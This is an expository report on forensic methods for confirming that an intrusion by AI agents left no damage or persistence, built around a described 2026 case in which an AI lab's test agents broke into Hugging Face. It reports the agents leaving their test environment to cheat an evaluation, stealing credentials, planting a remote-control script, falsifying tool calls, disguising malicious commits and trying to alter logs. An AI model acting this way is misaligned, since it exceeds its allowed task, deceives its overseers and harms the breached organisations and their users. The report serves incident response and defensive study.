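# Forensic methods for establishing that an autonomous intrusion left no damage or persistence

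## What has to be shown after an intrusion, and from what evidence

An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, whatever the intruder's aim. Incident response is the work of detecting an intrusion, containing it, investigating it and recovering from it. Much of that work is finding out what the intruder did, but customers, regulators and the organisation's own managers mostly want to hear that nothing is missing or broken and that nobody can get back in. Investigators try to establish this with digital forensics, the collection and analysis of computer data by methods that preserve its integrity.

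Showing that an intruder left no damage or persistence was already hard when all intruders were people. It is harder when the intruder is an AI agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out its own next steps. Several hundred agents can work at once, and they can try thousands of steps in a weekend along routes no investigator has seen before.

### Four claims inside "no harm"

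A statement that an intrusion did no harm bundles together four claims:

- No data taken: nothing the organisation held has passed out of its control.
- Nothing altered or destroyed: files, code, settings and services are as they were.
- Nothing left behind: no implant, which is a program or code change that gives the intruder continued control, remains on any system.
- No remaining way in: the intruder holds no working password, key, account or unrepaired flaw through which to return.

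The first two claims match the usual definition of a security incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the definition in federal law, under which an incident jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system. Theft is a loss of confidentiality, while alteration and destruction are losses of integrity and availability. The other two claims concern the future. A stolen password may not have harmed anyone yet, and the guidance deals with it under eradication, the removal of "persistence mechanisms and entry points".

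Evidence that supports one claim about an intrusion often doesn't support another. Proof that every file is intact doesn't show that nothing was stolen, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. An intruder can also keep access without leaving anything running on the victim's machines. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that obtained the key one of the company's internal services used to sign administrator passes. The agents could create a new pass whenever they wanted one, so they didn't need an implant. A search for hidden programs would have found nothing while they still had access.

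### One trace, or a whole search

If a company with 100 servers suspects that an intruder created an extra administrator account somewhere, an investigator may have to find only one such account to confirm it. An account on the ninth server that nobody can explain and that dates from the night of the break-in establishes that the intruder left one, regardless of what is on the other servers.

If the investigator finds nothing, the value of that result depends on coverage and sensitivity. Coverage is the share of relevant systems, time and activity for which evidence exists and somebody examined it. If the company has account lists from only 80 of its 100 servers, it knows nothing about accounts on the other 20. Sensitivity is the probability that the search finds an unauthorised account when the examined evidence contains one. The intruder may have named the account to look like a backup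 service, and a reviewer might spot the disguise nine times in ten. With this coverage and sensitivity, the search would miss an account on a randomly chosen server 28 times in 100. The company could still report "we found no unauthorised accounts", just as it could after a perfect search.

Counts from real investigations have this limit too. On 20 July 2026, responders at OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on the company's systems. There were therefore at least 22 such accounts, but whether the responders would have found any others depends on where they looked and how well their method recognised them.

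### Where the traces are

Investigators can examine only the records that exist, so the victim usually limits what an investigation can cover long before the break-in, by deciding what to record and how long to keep it.

Memory is the shortest-lived evidence. It holds the running programs, their open network connections and often the keys they are using, all of which disappear when the machine loses power. For that reason, NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) advises analysts to give such volatile data priority in many cases. An implant that exists only in memory may leave no other copy of itself.

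Disks hold files, installed programs, settings and the times at which files changed. This data can last as long as the machine does, and parts of a deleted file can survive until new data overwrites them. Much of the software in a modern data centre, however, runs in containers, which are isolated environments that the platform starts and discards automatically. A container may exist for only minutes, and discarding it normally deletes its local files.

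The two main kinds of network record are full captures and flow records. Full captures contain the traffic itself and take up so much storage that most organisations keep them for only days, if they make them at all. Flow records list only which address contacted which, when, and how many bytes passed, so they are small enough to keep for weeks or months. They can show that a large transfer left the network but not what was in it, and encryption often hides the content of a full capture as well.

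Cloud providers log administrative actions in a customer's account, such as starting a server or reading a stored secret. Identity systems log sign-ins and the issue of access tokens, which programs present in place of a password. Both kinds of log commonly last for weeks or months, depending on the provider and the subscription, unless the customer exports them to its own storage. Many services do not log every read of a stored file until the customer switches that on, which is the most important gap when investigating theft.

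Application logs are the records a piece of software keeps of its own use, such as web requests, database queries and downloads from a code repository. They vary more than any other source in how detailed they are and how long they last. Many have a fixed size, and new entries overwrite the oldest, so an intruder that sends thousands of requests an hour can unintentionally overwrite the records of its own first steps.

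Intrusions by AI agents can leave a kind of evidence that older cases lacked, the transcript. A transcript is the stored record of an agent's run, including its reasoning, its tool calls (the commands it issued) and their outputs. It often states the agent's purpose in plain words, whereas investigators have to infer a human intruder's purpose from actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on about 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These transcripts were flawed as evidence because they gave only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. They also captured only a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board they used to coordinate, and over 7% of the transcripts contained some tool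 calls that agents had deliberately falsified. The operator, the party running the agents, decides how long to store transcripts, and the victim has no copy unless the operator provides one.

Investigators can rarely establish a finding from one source. In a NIST example, a network alarm ties an event to a machine, that machine's audit log ties it to a user account, and a monitoring program on the machine shows what the account did. If the audit log has expired, investigators can't connect the alarm to the monitoring program's record. The guide also recommends forwarding copies of logs to secure central servers, where an intruder on the original machine cannot edit them, and making regular backups, which let an analyst see a system as it was on an earlier date. A backup can serve as a baseline, a record of the system's state that investigators know is sound and predates the intrusion. Without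 a baseline, they can list the files on a server but have few ways to tell which ones changed.

### How the work proceeds

For years NIST described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That model dates from a time when incidents were rare and most responders finished within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues observe that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they reorganize the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Lessons from all six feed back as they arise instead of at the end.

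The four claims come up mainly within Respond and Recover. Under the guidance, responders have to estimate how large the incident is and look for signs of persistence (anything that lets an intruder return or keep control) on possible targets as well as known ones. A superficial search, according to the guidance, leads them to underestimate the incident, which can then continue indefinitely somewhere they are not looking. The guidance gives no figure for how many machines to search or how sensitive the search should be, partly because the 2025 revision deliberately leaves out detailed procedures, which change too often and differ too much between organisations for a fixed document.

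Responders can avoid some of the searching by restoring a system from a clean backup or rebuilding it. Where a highly sophisticated intruder's methods are not fully known, the guidance accepts that they may have to replace the hardware. Replacing a machine ensures that nothing the intruder left remains on it, which most searches cannot do. But replacement does not show what the intruder had already copied, and it can destroy the evidence needed to find out if nobody preserved the disk and memory first.

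NIST's 2006 guide is still useful for handling evidence, although it predates the cloud services where many intrusions now take place. It divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Collectors rank sources by likely value, by how soon the data will vanish and by the effort of getting it; records held by an internet provider, for instance, typically require a court order. They then copy the data and compare a message digest (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) of the original with that of the copy. Examiners pick out the relevant data, perhaps five entries in a firewall log of millions. Analysts draw conclusions or determine that no conclusion can yet be drawn, which NIST treats as a proper result. When two explanations remain plausible, the report should give due consideration to each. An honest investigation of a negative claim will often end without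 a conclusion because the surviving records cannot settle the question.

### Two forms of autonomous intrusion

An autonomous intrusion is one in which AI agents choose the individual steps, whether or not a person set the goal. In one form, an attacker runs the agents. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, an article on a security blog, describes a case that the security company Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. An attacker broke into a publicly reachable programming notebook, took two cloud credentials from the machine running it and used them to fetch another key. The contents of a database were gone in under an hour. According to Sysdig, an agent led everything after the initial break-in.

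In the other form, agents given a test or task for a legitimate reason break into a system that was never part of it. The Hugging Face intrusion is the best-documented case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

The difference matters to an investigator chiefly because of who holds the transcripts. The investigator can ask a company whose test went wrong for them, and the company may want to help, but a criminal will not. The intruder's aim also differs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was, from the agent's point of view, an attempt to cheat on an evaluation. Although they were hunting for test answers, these agents installed a remote-control script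 on Hugging Face's servers and gathered credentials, since both were useful for the task. A harmless-sounding motive is therefore a poor reason to search less thoroughly for lasting access. A victim also cannot count on knowing which form it faces, and Hugging Face did not know for several days.

### The July 2026 case

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for public use. OpenAI, the operator, was testing internally how well its models could exploit software flaws. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for these tests. The outside investigators were two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

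On 8 July, agents under test reached the public internet and began looking for material related to their tasks. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board they shared, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. On 11 July the agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face production server. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, they had run code on 41 such servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay built from about 17,600 logged actions, ends on 13 July. That end date is the best available evidence for the day the agents lost access.

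Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to examine its test agents. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. The match identified OpenAI as the agents' operator, and OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July.

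Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) covered all four claims, with very different degrees of assurance. The company could not claim that no data had been taken, because the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, and it was still assessing whether customer data was affected. It used two standards for alteration, reporting "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets but describing its published software as "verified clean". To clear anything left behind, the company had removed the intruder's foothold and rebuilt the compromised machines. To prevent a return, it had closed the original flaw, replaced the credentials it knew to be affected, and begun replacing others in case that list was incomplete.

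## Reconstructing the intruder's actions and measuring what is missing

Each assurance in Hugging Face's disclosure depended on a list of what the intruder had done. Responders use the list to identify which credentials the intruder read, so they can replace them, and which machines it wrote to, so they can check them for changes. If an action is missing from the list, nobody looks for its effects. Investigators therefore have to build the list and then estimate how much of the intrusion it leaves out.

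### Building a timeline

A timeline puts events from many records into one order. Building one takes roughly six steps: collecting records, aligning their clocks, normalising, correlating, grouping, and testing against a second source. Investigators repeat the early steps whenever new records turn up.

Hugging Face collected its most useful records from a third party's code-testing service, which ran on the cloud provider Modal. The agents had taken over this service and launched the attack from it. While Hugging Face was cutting the agents off, it retrieved "some of the agent logs" from the service, according to the summary of its timeline that Schneier quotes. These logs showed the attack from the agents' side. Hugging Face compared them with its own logs from the dataset-processing servers, the containers on those servers, and its API, the interface through which outside programs use the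 site.

The analyst next aligns the clocks, because each machine stamps events with its own clock and clocks drift. If a server and an agent's log both record the same upload, and the server's entry is 40 seconds later, the analyst can shift one record by 40 seconds and check the correction against other shared events. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so it looked for points where an agent had learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and spread the steps in between evenly over the interval. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:20 at step 160. This method puts step 130 at 14:10, but if step 101 was a 15-minute download, step 130 happened at about 14:17.

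METR tested the method by hiding known times and predicting each one from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions fell within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because known times cluster together and the test used only places with other known times nearby. Timing errors matter when hundreds of agents are copying each other. At least three agents appear to have falsified a tool call shortly before the agent whose technique spread to the rest, but METR can't rule out that its timestamps put these events in the wrong order.

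Normalising means rewriting every record in one format, usually with the time, machine, account, action and result. If the intruder encoded its traffic, the analysts have to decode it first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had cut data into chunks, scrambled it with a key and compressed it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a company blog's summary, reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets that analysts found after reproducing the key. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* adds that the agents had leaked the key across their own logs, and that most of the newly found secrets were access tokens. Hugging Face deciphered most of the encrypted payloads (the scripts and data the agents sent), but it doesn't know what the rest contain.

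Correlating means finding the different records of one action. To run a command, an agent uploaded a dataset with instructions hidden in its settings. A Hugging Face server processed the dataset, ran the instructions and wrote the result to another dataset, which the agent then downloaded through the API. The agents' log shows what an agent sent, but an analyst needs the server's log or the returned result to learn whether the command ran.

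An earlier case shows how much depends on having both the agents' code and a record of their reasoning. On 11 May 2026 agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of Ruby code. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, worked from the packages and attributed them to OpenAI's agents. The packages contained code that tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw in the RubyGems server, but the researchers had no record of the agents' reasoning and write that they don't know whether the theft succeeded.

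Grouping the reconstructed actions makes them easier to read. Hugging Face's replay contains 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, which average fewer than three actions each. In *The Great Escape*, an analysis for Cisco's security group Talos, Fetterman (2026) points to two patterns that could help analysts sort a swarm's activity: bursts of commands separated by pauses while the model reasons, and the labels agents give themselves and their work. These labels can mislead, though. METR at first took "PHASEONE" on the message board for a stage in a joint project, and learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

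The daily totals, as noze reports them, are very uneven:

| Day in July 2026 | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up command channels |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's server clusters |
| 12 | 3,892 | Internal network, stolen credentials, source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Exfiltration, persistence, cleanup |

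### Checking the timeline against other records

METR's account agrees with this one on several points. Activity on the agents' message board also peaked on 11 July. METR dates the takeover of the launchpad to the morning of 9 July, and noze gives 04:01 UTC that day for the first commands with full control. In transcripts from 13 July, agents discover that their Hugging Face credentials have stopped working. One told the board that a token was now "conclusively" invalid, while another assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

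This agreement carries weight because METR worked mainly from OpenAI's internal records, which Hugging Face didn't have. It carries less weight on the technical details of the break-in, because METR relied on the two companies' own timelines for some of them.

The accounts differ on how many machines the agents reached. OpenAI confirmed that they had full control of at least one production machine, while noze and Hatagale both report, based on Hugging Face's timeline, that they spread to eleven. These figures are compatible, but a responder who had only OpenAI's report could have rebuilt too few machines.

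The number of intruders was also unclear from the victim's side. Hugging Face's timeline describes "an autonomous AI agent". HiddenLayer, a security company, studied files the intruder had left in two public repositories. Its report, *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), found that the same login procedure had been built from scratch at least three times and that four duplicate processes were running on one machine. HiddenLayer thought that short memory, resets or several copies of the model running in parallel could explain this, but couldn't tell which from the files. METR, which had the transcripts, could tell that about 700 agents took part. Responders need to know whether there was more than one agent, because finding one agent's backdoor is little evidence about whether another agent installed its own.

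HiddenLayer's figures also show why a coverage percentage needs a stated denominator. The company catalogued 544 objects in the two repositories and retrieved 510, or 94%. But the upload times span 8 hours and 36 minutes, or 8%, of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The files don't show either of the routes the agents first used to get in, and HiddenLayer warns readers not to take that absence as evidence.

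The largest outside check was Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which used public information to follow chains of shortened web links where agents had stored pieces of code. The researchers decoded more than 80,000 payloads and notified Hugging Face on 21 September. Hugging Face replied that it already had the payloads but hadn't known about this list of links.

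That supports Hugging Face's timeline. People who started from a different place, after learning that agents had tried to use their startup's product, found a huge body of material and apparently nothing in it that was new to Hugging Face. However, Hugging Face made the comparison itself, and it concerned payloads, which agents wrote but may never have run. The counts of 80,000 payloads and 17,600 actions therefore measure different things. Hugging Face also knew what the agents had written but did not know all the places where copies remained. The links had been public for more than two months and contained Hugging Face access keys, which the company had revoked in July.

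Few victims will have this many records to compare. Fetterman explains that the agents left public traces because the limits of their test environment forced them to improvise with public internet services. Attackers who build their own infrastructure leave fewer.

### METR's test for missing activity

METR's investigators, working on OpenAI's premises with data OpenAI supplied, had two main datasets. One was a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. METR reassembled the entries into roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was the set of transcripts, which was much too small at first.

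For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for known signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of the launchpad or of Hugging Face's internal systems. To see how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR traced three of them to an agent. OpenAI later searched more carefully and traced six of the fifteen. It then took about 300 messages clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the set of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

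A search based on known indicators had therefore missed about 70% of the activity. OpenAI then used a simpler rule, selecting any run of the two models on these tests between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's location. It supplied 1,196 transcripts this way, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR learned only from the larger set that agents had successfully falsified some of their tool calls.

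METR then repeated the test on a fresh sample of 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent in the set, though not to a particular action. It couldn't find an author for the last one. Some of the six came from agents whose transcripts broke off before the message appeared. Others came from periods erased by a container reset, which returned an agent's machine and memory to an earlier state and wiped the recent part of its transcript. METR concluded that agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A separate calculation from the resets alone put their share of the loss at 3–4%, which is consistent with those estimates.

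A sample of 100 gives only rough estimates of these figures. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97% for 93 successes, and from about 95% to just under 100% for 99.

The bigger limitation is that METR drew its messages from the board, and OpenAI had chosen most of the transcripts because they mentioned the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both, and sampling more messages would not reveal it. OpenAI's earlier search might have caught such an agent, but only if the agent left a sign that OpenAI already knew to look for.

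Agents also communicated outside the board. The board occupied one part of Artifactory, the software store from which OpenAI's test machines fetched packages. OpenAI estimates that this part held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. That was consistent with METR's understanding, but METR didn't investigate the estimate closely. Some agents exchanged files through an outside service or Hugging Face datasets. METR's scans suggested that these channels carried a small minority of the traffic, but METR couldn't measure them from its sample of board messages.

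Capturing 90% of board activity also does not mean capturing 90% of what agents did on Hugging Face's servers, because an agent could post one message and run a thousand commands. The harmful commands may be a tiny part of the total. Hatagale reports that 56 of Hugging Face's 17,600 actions, about 0.3%, were exfiltration. If a timeline of that size lacked only 1% of the actions, about 176 would be missing, which is about three times the number of known exfiltration actions.

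### Estimating what neither record shows

Investigators who have two separate lists of an intruder's actions can estimate how many actions appear on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Let *N* be the true number of actions. The victim's logs contain *n₁* of them, the attacker's logs contain *n₂*, and *m* actions are in both. Suppose that being in one list makes an action neither more nor less likely to be in the other. The victim's logs should then contain the same share of the attacker's list as they do of all actions:

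*m* / *n₂* = *n₁* / *N*, and therefore *N* = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*

Suppose the victim's logs contain 900 of the intruder's actions, the attacker's logs contain 800, and 720 appear in both. The victim's logs then contain 720 of the attacker's 800, or 90%. If they also contain 90% of all the intruder's actions, the total is 900 / 0.9 = 1,000. Together the logs contain 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different actions, so about 20 are missing from both.

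METR's test used half of this reasoning. METR found 93 of 100 board messages in the transcripts, which gives an estimate of *m* / *n₁*, the share of the board's messages that the transcripts contain. To estimate what the board was missing, METR would have had to draw posts from the transcripts and look for them on the board.

METR built a database of messages from the transcripts for another purpose. It contained about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, while the board held some 70,000 messages and files. METR doesn't think 40,000 messages had vanished. It attributes most of the excess to posts that agents attempted and the system rejected, for instance because they were too long, and some of it to duplicates. Comparing the lists too quickly can therefore mislead, and anyone using the formula has to separate attempts from successes first.

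Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the analyst in the example fails to recognise 72 of the 720 shared actions, *m* falls to 648 and the estimated total rises to 1,111, with 59 in neither list. False matches have the opposite effect and make the record look more complete than it is. Matching agents' actions is often difficult. HiddenLayer found that an intruder had run one exploit against six copies of a container within six minutes, with identical output. If the logs' clocks differ by a minute or two, an analyst can only guess which entries match.

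The most serious failure occurs when one cause hides an action from both lists. Suppose the intruder took another 200 actions inside containers that the victim's platform then discarded along with their logs, and resets wiped the same period from the attacker's records. Neither list changes, so the formula still gives 1,000 actions with 20 missing. The real figures are 1,200 and 220, but no calculation from the two lists can show this.

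A weaker connection between the lists also biases the result. Imagine 500 noisy actions, each with a 95% chance of appearing in either list, and 500 quiet ones, each with a 40% chance. Each list will hold about 675 actions, with about 531 in both. The estimated total is 858 when the truth is 1,000. The investigators will have seen 819 actions and will think that 39 are missing, when 181 are. In general the estimate comes out near

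*N* × *p₁p₂* / (*p₁p₂* + *c*)

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the average chances of an action appearing in each list, and *c* is the covariance, a measure of how far the two chances rise and fall together. If quiet actions are hard to see in both lists, *c* is positive and the estimate is too low. An intrusion is likely to have a positive *c*, since short-lived machines and encrypted traffic make actions harder to recover from either side.

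Hugging Face's summary gives one merged total, without the size of each list or the overlap, so outsiders can't apply the formula to the 17,600 actions. The company also used the agents' logs to interpret its own. That makes sense for finding as much as possible, but it biases the estimate, because an analyst who has seen an action in one log knows where to look for it in the other. This increases the overlap and makes the estimated number of missing actions too low. For a fair estimate, separate teams would have to extract the two lists before anyone compared them. A third list, such as the operator's transcripts, would help to show whether the first two miss the same actions, although some could still be missing from all three.

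### AI models as readers of the evidence

At two minutes per action, one analyst would need about 590 hours to read the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's log once. The company called reconstruction by hand "impractical" in its timeline, which forum user skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had AI agents read the whole log. The agents rebuilt the sequence of events, extracted indicators of compromise (traces such as the intruder's file hashes and addresses), listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real effects from decoys. The company says this took hours, while such work usually takes days.

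Hugging Face's analysis required submitting real attack commands to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Noze and Hatagale name the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR ran into similar blocks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned off the relevant filters for it. Most victims couldn't count on a provider doing this during an incident, and Hugging Face advises organizations to choose and test a model they can run themselves beforehand.

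Hugging Face's disclosure reports the speed of this analysis but no error rate. METR gives more detail about errors. It spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, and its analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left out a large amount of data when drafting a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

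Some of the mistakes were errors of judgement. An agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent that reported this didn't make clear that the act was deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other attackers had approved the submission. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. This bias is dangerous for a no-harm statement, because an analysis agent that accepts the intruder's description of a change as a "test" may not flag the change.

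METR's work also provides two rough measures of accuracy. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which METR judged three to six to be real. In the early attempt to trace messages, the first search found three authors and OpenAI's later search found six, so the first caught at most half of them. Both samples are tiny, and METR improved its methods between visits. Still, the results suggest that investigators should measure the sensitivity of an analysis agent's search before relying on an empty result.

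A second AI reader can search the same records, and the two-list formula can then estimate how many relevant entries both readers missed. The formula's weakness applies here too, because two copies of one model will tend to overlook the same entries, and their agreement will make the search look more complete than it was. METR's first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later search specifically for tampering found them in 96 transcripts but missed at least one more case, by the agent that had founded the message board.

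GPT-5.6 Sol had also been one of the attackers, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have detected a lie.

As the other check, METR's investigators read many board messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but they also say nobody could have done the whole job by hand in the time available. Even spot checks were slow, because a message that another agent understood at once often made no sense to a person who hadn't read the surrounding pages of transcript.

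## Whether the records themselves were altered

Even a complete set of logs can be misleading if the intruder was able to change them. On most systems a log is an ordinary file, and whoever administers the machine controls the program that writes it. An intruder with administrator rights can delete entries, rewrite them, add false ones, switch logging off or change the clock.

The possibility that an intruder altered the logs weakens a finding of no harm far more than a finding of harm. Investigators have little reason to suspect that an intruder invented an entry showing a database download, but if the log shows no download, there may not have been one or the intruder may have removed the entry. Suppose reviewers would spot a download in an untouched log 95% of the time, and half of all intruders with administrator rights remove the entry before the review. The search's sensitivity to downloads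 by these intruders falls to about 48%, although a clean log looks the same as it would without tampering.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents' main message board is weaker evidence because agents had administrator rights on the system that stored it. That system was Artifactory, OpenAI's internal software store. According to OpenAI, agents first gained those rights on 26 June. For about a week they could run commands under the service's own account, so a log of those commands would list the service as the user. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. Agents obtained administrator rights again on 13 July and controlled the surrounding cluster by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. METR searched the transcripts it had for tampering with the board and found attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. It thinks a significant alteration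 is unlikely, partly because the agents had little to gain from one, but it can't rule one out because it had no transcripts from 19 July.

### Deleted, edited, forged and missing entries

The best check depends on what the intruder did to the log.

| Problem | Example | What can reveal it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted entry | Entry 4,103 follows entry 4,101 | A gap in the numbering, an unusual silence, a copy held elsewhere | The intruder renumbers the entries or removes the whole end of the log, and no copy exists |
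| Edited entry | A sign-in from abroad now shows an office address | A copy held elsewhere, another system's record of the sign-in | No other system recorded it |
| Forged entry | A backup that never ran explains a large transfer | Times that don't fit the order of entries, no matching record on the backup server | The intruder controls both machines |
| Entry never made | The intruder reads a file on a server that doesn't log reads | Network records, a change to the logging settings | The action left no trace anywhere else |

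A program normally writes log entries in chronological order. If an entry stamped 02:10 sits between two stamped 03:40, someone may have inserted it later. Clock corrections and delayed messages produce the same pattern, so an analyst needs another machine's record before calling the entry a forgery.

A gap is easier to notice in a log that normally fills at a steady rate, so some systems write a "heartbeat", a routine entry at fixed intervals. One agent in the July intrusion built its own heartbeat to study the container resets that kept interrupting the agents. It had a background program post regular updates to the message board, and a break in the updates showed when a reset had happened.

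Comparing sources is the most general check, because an intruder has to alter every record of an event to hide it, and some of those records may belong to another company. But comparison doesn't help much when the entries are authentic but misleading. OpenAI reports that on 12 July an agent used a pass forged with Hugging Face's own signing material to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. In a log that records only the name on the pass, the user would appear to have downloaded the file. OpenAI's test workloads shared a single Artifactory credential until early July, so investigators couldn't tell one agent from another in a log that identified users by credential.

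An intact log can also contain false descriptions written by the intruder. The agent that disguised its malicious submission to Hugging Face titled it "Draft: CI diagnostics", and METR found another agent that had described a malicious settings file as "parser format validation". The repository's history preserves these descriptions as they were written, so investigators have to read the change itself.

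### Collecting the shortest-lived evidence first

Some evidence disappears without any tampering, and responders destroy more when they shut an intruder out. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), written for the internet's technical community, sets out the standard rule of collecting evidence in order from the most volatile to the least. Collectors start with the processor's registers and cache, then take memory, including the lists of running programs and network routes, followed by temporary files, the disk, and logs on other machines. A team can work on several machines in parallel but should go step by step on each one.

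Memory can also reveal an altered log. If a program is running in memory but the log has no entry for its start, either someone removed the entry or the machine never recorded one.

The order needs adjusting for modern intrusions. Collectors should copy a container's files along with its memory, since neither normally outlasts the container. An intruder who still has administrator rights can delete a disk log within seconds. Disconnecting the machine from the network while leaving the power on preserves its memory and blocks new commands, although a program already running can still delete files. On 20 July OpenAI's responders ended six pods (groups of containers) that agents had created. Ending a pod stops its activity but also destroys its memory unless someone has copied it first.

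If collectors compute a digest on 20 July, it can show that nobody has changed their copy since then, but not whether an intruder edited the original on 19 July.

### Logs that resist rewriting

The simplest protection is the central log server that NIST recommends, if entries reach it immediately. The server needs separate administrators and passwords, because intruders look for it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude tried stolen credentials on the targets' logging systems and databases.

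In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, addressed the case of a server that can't contact a trusted machine all the time. Their method lets the server keep its own log in a form that exposes later changes to old entries. The server and the trusted machine first share a secret key, *K*₁. For each entry *E*ᵢ the server then takes three steps:

1. It updates a running fingerprint of the log: *Y*ᵢ = *H*(*Y*ᵢ₋₁, *E*ᵢ).
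2. It stores an authentication code with the entry: *Z*ᵢ = MAC(*K*ᵢ, *Y*ᵢ). Only someone who has the key can compute this code.
3. It computes the next key, *K*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*K*ᵢ), and erases *K*ᵢ.

*H* is a one-way hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who steals *K*₄ can compute *K*₅ and every later key, but not *K*₃. The trusted machine still has *K*₁, so it can compute all the keys and check all the codes. The full method also encrypts each entry with a key derived from *K*ᵢ, so an intruder can't read older entries.

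Suppose an intruder takes full control of a server at 02:10, when the server holds only *K*₄:

| Entry | Time | What the log shows | What happened | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:50 | Nightly backup finished | The same | *K*₁ |
| 2 | 02:07 | User "deploy" signed in from an unknown address | The intruder signed in | *K*₂ |
| 3 | 02:09 | "deploy" became an administrator | The same | *K*₃ |
| 4 | 02:15 | Backup ran again | The intruder copied the customer database | *K*₄ |
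| None | 02:20 | Nothing | The intruder read a file of passwords | None |
| 5 | 02:40 | "deploy" signed out | The intruder stayed connected | *K*₅ |

If the intruder changed the address in entry 2, *Y*₂ and every later fingerprint would change, and new codes for entries 2 and 3 would require keys that the server has erased. If the intruder deleted both entries, the next entry would become the second and need a code made with the erased key *K*₂. The intruder could delete everything after entry 1, but then couldn't add a valid new entry or close the log properly, and the trusted machine would discover this the next time it checked.

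Entries 4 and 5 are false but pass every check, because the intruder had *K*₄ and could compute *K*₅. The server didn't log file reads, so the log contains no record of the password theft to protect. The log is also briefly vulnerable while the server is writing an entry, because an intruder who takes over before the server erases the current key can rewrite that entry.

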